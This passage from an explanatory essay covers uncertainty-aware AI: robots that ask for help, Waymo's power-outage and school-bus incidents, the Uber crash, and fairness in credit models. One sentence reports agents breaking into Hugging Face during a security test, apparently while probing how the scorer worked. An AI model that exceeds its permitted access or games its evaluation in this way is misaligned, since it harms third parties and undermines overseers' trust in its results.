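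The model trains on pairs of demonstrations, with the unsafe patch in the same place in both. If one expert uses a crossing, that crossing must be safe in this episode, so the probability that a second expert uses it rises from 22.5% to 30%. The ratio C is then 22.5/30, or 0.75, and 1 − C is 0.25, the probability that the crossing is unsafe. If one expert walks round the shore, the probability that a second expert does the same stays at 10%, so C for that path is 1.

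Johnson and colleagues allowed only paths whose C was within 0.05 of 1. In the paths they show, the agent still crosses the lake when it can see the patch and keeps to the shore when it cannot. The model's training data contained no unsafe crossings. In the invented example, a filter based on raw probability would have favoured the ice, because each crossing is more than twice as probable as the shore path.

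The test can only reject paths, so the agent reaches its goal only because a safe path round the lake exists. Without one, the test would reject every path whenever the patch was out of sight, and the agent would have to stay on the bank. That would be fine if the bank were safe and nobody urgently needed the agent to arrive, but staying put could be the worst choice for an agent already standing on cracking ice.

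The experts must also use the safe path often enough, and for reasons unrelated to the hidden danger. If they walked round the shore only when the unsafe patch was in one of its four positions, and then only 40% of the time, the model would still give the shore path a probability of 10%, but seeing one expert take it would raise this to 40%. C would be 0.25, and the test would reject the safest path. This can happen because C measures how consistently experts would take a path, which doesn't always match how safe it is.

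The experiment is a proof of concept under favourable conditions. The experts never make mistakes, each pair of demonstrations shares the same hidden danger, and the only downside of caution is a longer walk.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot with no safe path may still be able to ask a person for help. KnowNo, an early system of this kind from 2023, used a language model to plan a robot's tasks in words. It relied on *conformal prediction*, which uses examples with known answers to turn a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers, called a prediction set. Developers find the cut-off at which the set would have included the right answer in, say, 90% of those examples, then apply it to new cases. If the new cases come from the same source, the set will include the right answer at least 90% of the time. KnowNo asked the user for help when the set contained more than one plan.

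This guarantee covered the choice of plan but not its execution. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, point out that KnowNo assumed the robot could carry out any plan it chose. Their system samples several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and describes it in words. A model that handles both images and text then picks the outcome that best matches the user's instruction, or "none of the above".

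If conformal prediction leaves one outcome in the set, the robot goes ahead. If it leaves several, the robot asks the user what they meant, for example whether an object should go on the left or the right. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to correct its movements, and later learns from the correction. Separating the last two cases saves people effort, because answering a question is much easier than guiding a robot. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model making the choice.

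In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) tested another approach on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The robot looks up expert demonstrations that resemble the scene in front of it and uses them to choose its next movement. Relevant demonstrations do not always help. In one task, the robot found demonstrations of putting a bowl on a cabinet but still moved the bowl away from the cabinet.

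In one study, an extra component learned to predict how far a robot's chosen movement would be from an expert's. When the predicted distance exceeded a threshold, an expert supplied the movement instead. Across three underlying models and four groups of tasks, this raised the average success rate by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same kind of robot that couldn't ask an expert.

Liu and colleagues choose the threshold by running whole tasks and counting the failures. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 10%, and a threshold produces four failures in 100 runs. If its true failure rate were 10%, four or fewer failures would occur only about 2.4% of the time, so the threshold looks safe. But someone who tries 20 thresholds may find one that does well by luck. To keep the overall chance of approving an unsafe threshold below 5%, they would accept at most two failures in 100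 runs. Among the thresholds that pass, they pick the one with the fewest requests for help.

Testing whole tasks matters because a robot can differ from an expert without doing anything wrong. Yuan and colleagues note, for instance, that there are several good ways to grasp a cup. A predictor trained on the distance between the robot's movements and the expert's may therefore trigger needless questions. It also does not separate epistemic uncertainty from variation among experts.

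The trade-off between success and help is clearest in *ENCP* (2026), which describes a simulated agent that follows written directions through buildings. At each step, the agent forms a prediction set of possible actions and asks for help if the set is too large:

| The agent asks when the set contains | Ask rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | 0% | 71.2% |
| more than 15 actions | 6.4% | 76.9% |
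| more than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| any number of actions other than one | 68.7% | 98.8% |

Additional requests for help add less as the agent asks more often. The first 6.4-percentage-point increase in the asking rate raised the success rate by 5.7 points, whereas the last 36.4-point increase raised it by only 7.7. Some of the improvement would also occur if the agent asked at random times, since the helper in this simulation knows the whole map and never makes a mistake. The success rates therefore depend on both the quality of the agent's uncertainty estimates and the quality of the helper.

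The guarantees behind these systems can fail because ordinary conformal prediction treats cases as interchangeable, while a robot's earlier actions affect what it meets later. With a target of 90%, the ordinary method's sets in *ENCP* included the right action only 85.4% of the time. The paper's corrected method reached 96.5%, but its average set grew from 2.6 actions to 6.7, so a robot that asks for help whenever a set exceeds a given size would ask more often. *INSIGHT* (2025), a related study of robots that request help, found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline. Its most reliable triggers came from models that tracked how the robot's uncertainty changed over time and were trained on detailed labels of when help was needed.

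### Too many questions in San Francisco

On public roads, helpers can be busy, slow or wrong. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driverless taxis on the streets at the time.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. During a power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but the outage also caused a surge in these requests. The surge created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

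Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. Cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage.

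Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any given time to help its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put that fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or roughly 36 per worker. That can be enough on an ordinary day, when cars mostly need help for unrelated reasons, but a power cut can leave hundreds of them needing help at once.

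Queues grow quickly once requests exceed capacity. If 70 workers each answer one request a minute and 100 requests arrive every minute, 900 will be waiting after half an hour, and a new request will take about 13 minutes to reach a worker. These rates are invented, but the real problem may have been worse than this calculation shows. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have needed to free particular cars first. He suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays keep getting worse.

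Accounts differ on why cars went without answers. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, whereas Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Fortune reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. Waymo paused service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

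Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It has since said it is giving the cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark signals "more decisively". Asking less often is a sensible remedy if most of the requests were unnecessary, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually manage. But the crossings do not show how many of the cars that asked would have made a mistake without an answer.

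Gridlock in San Francisco during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations again involved stalled Waymo vehicles. Mayor Daniel Lurie then called for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### A wrong answer in Austin

Three weeks after the power cut, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, got a quick but wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is still examining the incident. Its preliminary account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

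At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction stopped first. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus and another car followed it, but nobody crashed.

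Shepardson (2026) wrote in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question. The NTSB gives only the order of events. It does not explain the agent's mistake and has not yet determined the probable cause. When the investigation opened in January 2026, CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that it could take 12 to 14 months.

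The car had correctly stopped and asked about the fact that mattered, but it then did the wrong thing because it acted on the answer. A helper who is right more often than the model can still make the system more dangerous. To use invented numbers again, suppose the car's own evidence gives a 90% chance that the signals are active, and remote agents answer correctly 95% of the time.

If the car stays put whenever its own evidence looks like this, it will be wrong in 10% of cases, but each mistake will only be an unnecessary wait. If it always follows the agent, it will be wrong in 5% of cases, but in nine out of ten of those it will drive past a bus with active signals. Following the agent therefore halves the overall error rate but raises dangerous errors from 0% of cases to 4.5%.

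A safer car would treat the answer as one more piece of evidence. With these numbers, a "No" lowers the chance that the signals are active from 90% to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. That is still far too high to drive past a bus that may be loading children. The car could ask a second agent or keep waiting until the bus leaves.

A single mistake does not show how often remote agents are wrong, and Waymo cars have also passed school buses for other reasons. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall over a software fault that could make its cars do this. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements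 and had received no citations since March.

### Doubt without braking in Tempe

In both Waymo cases, uncertainty at least led the cars to stop and request help. Signs of uncertainty had no such effect in an earlier crash, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's final report, from 2019, describes what the car's software did in the seconds before impact.

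The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent stops for false alarms. The car started to slow and sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before it hit her. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

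A car at 40 miles an hour covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and can brake to a stop in about 25 metres on a dry road, so there was time to act on the doubt. The changing classifications were a fairly obvious sign that the system did not know what was ahead, though they were not a calibrated measure of fit. With a rule to slow down whenever an object near its path kept changing class, the car could have acted on that sign without first identifying the object.

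Software can also continue into danger without signaling uncertainty. In a 2026 recall notice, NHTSA warned that Waymo's software might let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and "continue driving at speed". Waymo restricted its freeway driving while it developed a remedy. In November 2026, California ordered the company to stop driving on the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

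A ban on freeway driving is a crude form of abstention that keeps cars off many stretches of road they would have handled well. But it doesn't depend on the car detecting, as it drives, that its model is unsuited to the situation, which is an advantage when the model has already failed to detect this before.

### What a fallback needs

These cases suggest that how safe a fallback is depends heavily on where the system waits. A car parked at the kerb can wait an hour for an answer, but one stopped in a junction may be blocking an ambulance. Under the industry's scale of driving automation, a level 4 car must handle failures by itself and come to a safe stop, whereas a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith has argued for several years that the scale should set a minimum standard for such a stop. He says a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably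 only level 3.

The fallback must also finish before the danger arrives:

time until harm > time to detect the problem + time in the queue + time to answer + time to act

In Tempe, detecting the impending collision and waiting out the built-in delay used up nearly all the available time, and no remote helper could have answered in what was left. Moving to a safe state leaves much more time to find out what is wrong, so slowing down early is often a better response to doubt than asking a question. A vehicle can slow down before anyone has identified the problem.

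The queue depends on how many systems need help at once, and that number can be highest when help matters most. Averages from ordinary days are a poor guide, because a power cut, flood or earthquake can affect a whole fleet. A company can employ more helpers, and it can take cars off the road as soon as the queue starts to grow, as Koopman suggested. Cyprus Mail reported that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had introduced a triage system to prioritize problems. But the SFCTA noted that the company would not give the ratio of remote workers to cars in operation, or say when it would increase its capacity. Without that information, outsiders cannot work out how many simultaneous requests the remote workers could handle.

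Adding helpers is useful only if, like the paid expert in the earlier example, they have information the model lacks. A remote worker who sees a blurred picture from the same cameras may have no more information than the car. Companies could measure this by occasionally sending helpers recorded cases with known answers and counting dangerous mistakes separately from harmless ones. The rule for combining helpers' answers also matters. If a wrong "go" could kill someone and a wrong "wait" causes a minute's delay, two helpers should probably have to agree before overriding the car's decision to stop.

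Meeting one of these needs can make another harder to meet. In San Francisco, a confirmation request could prevent a mistake at a dark signal, but each request also lengthened the queue for everyone else. A company might try to shorten the queue by having its staff answer faster, which would give them less time to study the picture. The ask rate that works best for one robot with a perfect helper may therefore be much too high for a large fleet with an ordinary support team.

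### Unsafe actions despite a good fit

Even a good fallback starts only if the model reports a poor fit, and a system that predicts its surroundings accurately can still act dangerously because its developers gave it the wrong task or ranked its goals badly.

Waymo's December 2025 recall over school buses is partly an example of this. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After a software release in August 2025, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions.

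The new software had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and poor predictions may have contributed. But better predictions alone would not have removed the danger, because even a car that really is in the way of a school bus should stay where it is while children are boarding. Waymo's remedy gave staying stopped for the bus priority over getting out of its way.

More capable systems can pursue a badly chosen goal further. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

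One reply is that a system can also be uncertain about its goal. Yuan and colleagues' robot, for example, asks a question when an instruction could mean two things. Reporting uncertainty therefore also helps with some badly specified tasks. It doesn't help when the goal is clear but wrong. If everyone who supplied the training data had put speed ahead of safety on the frozen lake, the model could have crossed thin ice with a C of 1.

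## Unfair decisions that come from poor fit

A model that cannot tell two kinds of people apart gives both the same prediction, the average for the whole group. If a lender, employer or hospital acts on that average, some people are denied a loan, job or treatment that they would have got if the decision-maker had known more about them. Poor fit can therefore make decisions unfair even when nobody intends it. Much of the evidence for this comes from lending.

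### A thousand loan applicants

Suppose 1,000 people with short credit histories apply for a loan, and a model predicts that each has a 20% chance of default. The lender refuses anyone above 15%, so it refuses them all. In fact, half have a 5% chance of default and half have a 35% chance. The 500 low-risk applicants would have got loans if the lender had known their true risk.

The predictions are calibrated. If the lender had approved everyone, about 25 of the low-risk applicants and 175 of the high-risk ones would have defaulted, which is 20% of the total, as predicted. Only the epistemic variance shows the problem. Every applicant's true risk is 15 percentage points above or below the prediction, so the variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. It would be 0 if every applicant's true risk were 20%.

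The lender can learn from the report that more information could separate the 500 good applicants from the rest, though not which applicants they are. It could ask for bank statements or rent records, or offer small first loans and raise the limit for people who repay. A cut-off of 15% suits a lender that gains 15 on each repaid loan and loses 85 on each default, because the expected profit is 15 − 100p, where p is the chance of default. On average, a low-risk loan earns 10 and a high-risk loan loses 20. A check that revealed everyone's true risk would let the lender earn 10 from half the applicants, so it would be worth up to 5 per applicant. It would be worth nothing if everyone had a 20% risk, because the lender would still reject them all.

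This calculation includes only the lender's profit. If the check cost 6 per applicant, a lender that cared only about profit would keep refusing all 1,000, however accurately the model reported its uncertainty. The good applicants would get loans only if someone, such as a regulator that required the check, also counted what they lose by being refused.

Poor fit can also favour people. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk for another 1,000 applicants, but half have a 2% risk and half an 18% risk. The lender approves them all, including 500 it would refuse if it knew their true risk. Whether poor fit harms or helps a group's members therefore depends partly on whether their average risk is above or below the cut-off.

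The variance in lending is hard to measure because each loan has only one outcome. Two loans to the same borrower would not give independent responses, since a borrower who loses their job may default on both.

A lender could instead collect extra information on a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If calibrated predictions based on that information put half of them at 10% and half at 30%, the variance of the original prediction is at least 0.01. But to check that the new predictions are calibrated, the lender would have to approve some of these applicants and see who repays.

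### Evidence from US mortgages

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this problem in the US mortgage market. They linked the credit records of 50 million anonymised people to property deeds, lender information, and marketing data. In the linked data, they classed applicants in the bottom quarter by estimated income as low-income, and used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. They then tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default.

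Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years. They then measured how often the score ranked someone who defaulted as riskier than someone who did not. It did so 7% less often for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less often for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants.

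A model can rank one group's applicants less accurately even if it fits that group well. If everyone in a group has the same 20% risk, even a perfect model can't rank those who will default above those who won't. Blattner and Nelson therefore built a mathematical model of lending that separates epistemic uncertainty from chance. Each applicant has a true probability of default, and the lender sees two noisy signals of it, a credit score and other information. A refusal is an error if a lender who knew the true probability, but not whether the applicant would default, would have approved the loan. By that standard, refusing the 500 good applicants is an error.

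Estimating the noise required knowing how risky the applicants at the margin of approval were. US regulators regularly examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. The default rate on these extra loans shows how risky marginal borrowers are. If lenders had no useful information, marginal borrowers would default about as often as the average borrower, so a larger difference between the two default rates means lenders have better information.

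The estimated standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of non-minority applicants. In a simulation, making the scores equally precise for both groups raised minority approvals by 8 percentage points and closed about half the gap between the groups. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer mistaken refusals. For low-income applicants, approvals rose by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores also prevented some mistaken approvals.

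These results depend on assumptions, including that the noise and applicants' underlying risk both follow bell curves and that lenders compete perfectly. The estimates come from refinancing loans, and the effect of the bank examinations was statistically weak for low-income applicants.

The lenders in this model already know how noisy the scores are for each group, which is in effect a report of misfit, and they still refuse many good applicants. All the simulated gains come from reducing the noise, so they show what better information could achieve, not what the report achieves by itself. In another simulation, lenders had only the credit score, and the gap in mistaken refusals widened. These results support using the report to decide when to collect more information.

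### A better model or better data?

Blattner and Nelson also examined why scores are less accurate for some groups. They trained their own models on about 365,000 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. The gap in accuracy barely changed when they trained a separate model for each group or gave the groups equal weight in training.

Differences in the credit reports explained about half of the gap. The score ranked pairs of applicants correctly 72% of the time when they had only one or two accounts, compared with 85% when they had 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. The rest of the gap was mainly among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that first defaults may be harder to predict in disadvantaged groups because their incomes are less stable. If so, some of the gap is aleatoric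 at the time of application, and a longer credit history would not remove it.

Better algorithms alone may not be enough to make lending decisions fair, and people may also need more opportunities to build a credit record. When lenders refuse someone, that person adds no repayments to their file, so their next score may be just as unreliable. The lender also never learns whether they would have repaid.

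By contrast, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found that their model was more accurate than ordinary credit scores, especially for disadvantaged groups, though it used the same kind of information. They combined a neural network with a method that builds many decision trees, each correcting earlier errors, and trained the model on credit records from a panel of one million US households. The table shows how often each method ranked a person who defaulted as riskier than one who did not.

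| Group | Credit score | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85.6% | 90.6% |
| Lowest fifth by income | 73.5% | 85.5% |
| Under 30 | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Minority | 80.2% | 88.1% |

The new model was almost as accurate for people with short or narrow credit histories as for those with fuller ones. The two studies' results may differ partly because Blattner and Nelson looked at mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy looked at people with credit records in general. The effect on minority borrowers was also less clear than it appears in the table. In the full sample, Albanesi and Vamossy counted people as minority if they lived in areas where most residents were Black or Hispanic, and this group rose slightly in the ranking. Among mortgage borrowers whose race they could observe directly, Black and Hispanic borrowers fell by about one percentile.

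Their data also show that an average can hide large differences in risk. The industry puts borrowers with credit scores of 500 to 600 in one "subprime" category, and 44% of them defaulted within two years. The new model put about 15% of these borrowers in the riskiest category, where 92% defaulted, and another 22% in a safer category, "near prime", where only 17% did. If a lender treated all subprime borrowers alike, the default rates in the study imply an epistemic variance of at least 0.065, or a typical error of about 25 percentage points. Part of this variance comes from the width of the category, so a lender could reduce it by using the exact score.

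Lenders can remove much of the misfit with a better model and the data they already have if Albanesi and Vamossy are right, but they need more information about each applicant if Blattner and Nelson are right. The epistemic variance doesn't show which explanation is correct, because it measures the size of the error, not its cause.

### Calibration for every identifiable group

*Multicalibration* is meant to prevent a model from giving good applicants only the average score for their group. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) point out in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that a model can be perfectly calibrated for a disadvantaged community while giving everyone in it the community's average chance of repaying a loan. This harms the members who are most likely to repay. Requiring calibration for each race or sex does not solve the problem, because those groups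 are too broad.

They start with a large collection of overlapping groups, such as every group that a combination of four facts about a person can define. For every group S and every prediction v, a multicalibrated model must satisfy

| v − average true probability among members of S who receive prediction v | ≤ α

where α is a small permitted error. The training method looks for a group and a prediction that break this rule, moves those predictions towards the correct average, and repeats. This need not cost any accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can make any existing model multicalibrated without increasing its squared distance from the true probabilities.

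Suppose the loan application asks about rent, and the 500 low-risk applicants are the ones who have always paid it on time. Their average risk is 5%, so a prediction of 20% violates multicalibration. Correcting this would change their prediction to 5% and everyone else's to 35%, and the lender would approve the 500. The epistemic variance would fall from 0.0225 to 0.

If the form doesn't ask about rent, and nothing else on it separates the two kinds of applicant, a prediction of 20% for everyone is already multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define the true probability as the probability given all the information available to the algorithm, so by their definition 20% is correct. But a lender who could ask about rent would want to know that the applicant's answer might change the prediction. Multicalibration corrects misfit that the available data can reveal, while epistemic variance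 can also measure misfit caused by facts the model doesn't have.

Multicalibration has a practical advantage in lending because it needs only one outcome per person. But a lender that refuses everyone with a short credit history will have no outcomes for them. The groups must also be large enough to check. If 40 borrowers each have a 20% risk, anywhere from 4 to 13 defaults would be unsurprising, so the observed rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

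Small groups cause the same problem for other fairness checks. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that common measures often indicate unfairness in small groups when the difference is only noise. It proposes statistical tests that account for a group's size and identify when there is too little data to detect a difference. A lack of data can make a model fit a group badly and make the poor fit hard to prove.

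### When equally good models disagree

Two models can have the same overall accuracy and still make opposite decisions about the same person. Whether that person gets a loan or a job may therefore depend on chance differences in how the company's model was trained.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often decisions depend on such accidents. They resampled the training data to create 101 slightly different versions, trained a model on each, and compared the models' decisions about the same people. Their measure, *self-consistency*, is the chance that two of these models agree about a person, which is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly.

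One test used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. About half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so their decisions were effectively random. Decisions were more stable on Old Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, where most people had a self-consistency above 0.9.

Cooper and colleagues then combined the models into one system that abstained when self-consistency was below 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 must make the same prediction to meet that threshold. On Old Adult, the average error of a single model was 17%. The combined system's error was 8% on the people it made decisions about, and would have been close to 40% on the rest. But it abstained often, and at different rates for men and women. On COMPAS, the same rule would have left almost half the cases undecided.

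A second version averaged out some of the variation between models before applying the rule. It abstained less, but its error on Old Adult was 14%. Abstaining also did not always narrow the differences between groups. On 2017 mortgage data from New York, the simpler version cut the rate of false negatives, or wrong predictions of "no", from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for others. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points.

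In most of the datasets, Cooper and colleagues found little difference in error rates between groups once they accounted for this variation. They argue that earlier studies may have overstated unfairness by testing only a few models. They also mention later work by Ko and colleagues, which found that combining deep neural networks made them fairer. These results are based on errors measured against the recorded outcomes, so they can't show whether those outcomes were fair.

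A decision can be arbitrary even when the model fits well. Suppose an applicant's true risk of default is 15%, which is also the lender's cut-off, and half the models predict 14% while the other half predict 16%. Each model is off by only one percentage point, but the decision depends on which one the lender uses. The lender expects to break even on this loan and may not care about the outcome, but the applicant probably does.

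The models may instead agree about the 1,000 people with short credit histories. If every model predicts about 20% and refuses them all, self-consistency is 1, even though half the refusals are mistakes. Checking for disagreement would miss these people, just as an ensemble misses an error that all its members share.

### Equal uncertainty as a standard of fairness

Most fairness measures compare a model's decisions or errors across groups. *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure* (Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing uncertainty as well. It defines a model as fair if its average uncertainty is the same for each group. Developers can apply the test separately to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A version for individuals requires similar people to receive similarly uncertain predictions.

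Kuzucu and colleagues use artificial datasets to show that this standard is independent of the usual ones. A model can have equal error rates for two groups but be more uncertain about one, or be equally uncertain about both but make more errors on one. They suggest that the type of uncertainty can help explain a problem. High epistemic uncertainty for one group may mean that the developer needs more data about it, while high aleatoric uncertainty may mean that the data is noisy.

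Comparing uncertainty between groups is useful for finding problems, but equal uncertainty is a poor definition of fairness. A lender could achieve it by throwing away data about the group it knows best, which would help nobody. Even a perfect model could be more uncertain about one group than another. If everyone in one group has a 10% risk of default and everyone in another has a 20% risk, their aleatoric variances are 0.09 and 0.16. Better predictions would not remove this difference, because it comes from the risks themselves.

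Kuzucu and colleagues estimate uncertainty with Bayesian neural networks, which can also miss an error like the one about applicants with short credit histories. If the networks missed such an error, the model would pass the test even for the people it treats worst.

### Unjust processes and wrong targets

The argument that reporting misfit prevents unfair decisions is weakest when the process being modeled is unjust or the model is built to predict the wrong thing. Better fit does not remove this unfairness, and a report of misfit gives no warning of it.

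*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines an algorithm that helped select patients for extra care by predicting their future health costs as a proxy for their health needs. The US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

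Of two equally sick patients, one might cost $12,000 next year and the other $9,000 because she has trouble getting appointments. Even if a model predicted both costs exactly, with an epistemic variance of 0, a programme that accepted patients with predicted costs above $10,000 would turn the second patient away. The low reported variance might even make staff more confident in the decision.

Testing the scores' calibration against a direct measure of health within each racial group would expose the problem, because Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score. But someone must first decide that health need is the right target and find a way to measure it.

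Policing data can mislead in a similar way. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police patrol one more heavily and make twice as many arrests there. A model that fits the arrest records perfectly will rate that neighbourhood as twice as risky. If police respond by sending more patrols, they will make more arrests there, which will appear to confirm the prediction. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes this feedback loop and argues that changes to the model alone cannot prevent the discrimination that results.

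In lending, the risk itself may result from unfair treatment. If discrimination has kept a community's wages low, its members may really have a 20% chance of default. A lender that used a perfectly fitted model and refused anyone with a risk above 15% would refuse them all, including the 80% who would have repaid. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit their method to discrimination that arises when a model learns from data, and do not claim to correct injustice already in the data. Whether the lender should refuse these applicants is a moral and political question, and we can't settle it by measuring how well the model fits.

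Other tests can detect some unfairness that a model's report of poor fit would miss. Ferrara describes one that trains a second model to predict a person's race, sex or other protected characteristic from explanations of the first model's decisions. If the second model predicts better than chance, the first treats the groups differently, even if both groups receive the same share of favourable decisions. Such a test might have detected the use of surnames in the model for solar-panel loans in India.

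The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both wrong predictions and unjust procedures. Authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deeply into debt, and some had to sell their homes. Dobbe writes that algorithms played a central role and discriminated by ethnicity and income. A report of poor fit might have led officials to question some of the accusations. But Dobbe also found that the system used illegitimate inputs and had no safeguards, and he argues that families needed proper legal protection and a way to dispute its decisions. Officials who treated a risk score as grounds for punishment might well have ignored a warning that the score was unreliable.

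## When declining to decide is unfair

A lender that sends the applications its model is uncertain about to a loan officer will probably make fewer mistakes overall, but it may treat some applicants less fairly. The decisions the model still makes may become more accurate for most people but less accurate for a minority. The model may also refer some groups to the loan officer more often than others, which harms them if the officer is slow or prejudiced and helps them if the officer is generous.

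### Higher average accuracy, lower accuracy for some

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies models that abstain when their confidence is below a threshold. It uses five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube or other device. A correct answer matters most for these patients, because doctors may not have diagnosed or treated them yet.

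Some invented numbers show what abstaining can do to such patients. Suppose a model reads X-rays from 1,000 people, of whom 100 have untreated fluid:

| | 900 other patients | 100 patients with untreated fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 540 | 20 |
| Unsure and right | 225 | 25 |
| Unsure and wrong | 108 | 25 |
| Confident and wrong | 27 | 30 |
| Accuracy if the model always answers | 85% | 45% |
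| Accuracy if it abstains when unsure | 95% | 40% |

Abstaining raises overall accuracy from 81% to 91% but lowers accuracy for patients with untreated fluid from 45% to 40%. A hospital that checked only the average would miss this drop. Most of the model's confident answers about these patients are wrong because it treats the absence of a tube as a sign that there is no fluid.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which measures how far a score lies from the decision boundary and on which side. The margin equals the model's confidence when the answer is right, and minus the confidence when it is wrong. A model with threshold τ abstains on all margins between −τ and τ, so

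accuracy = share of margins above τ ÷ (share above τ + share below −τ)

Suppose one group's margins follow a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The model is correct for 84% of this group, and abstaining on margins between −1 and 1 raises its accuracy to 96% on the cases it still decides. If another group's curve has the same shape but is centred on −0.2, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 42% to 35%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and many other symmetric shapes, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy if the model starts at 50% or above and reduces it if the model starts lower.

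In their experiments, average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. The results for the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention, were much less consistent:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
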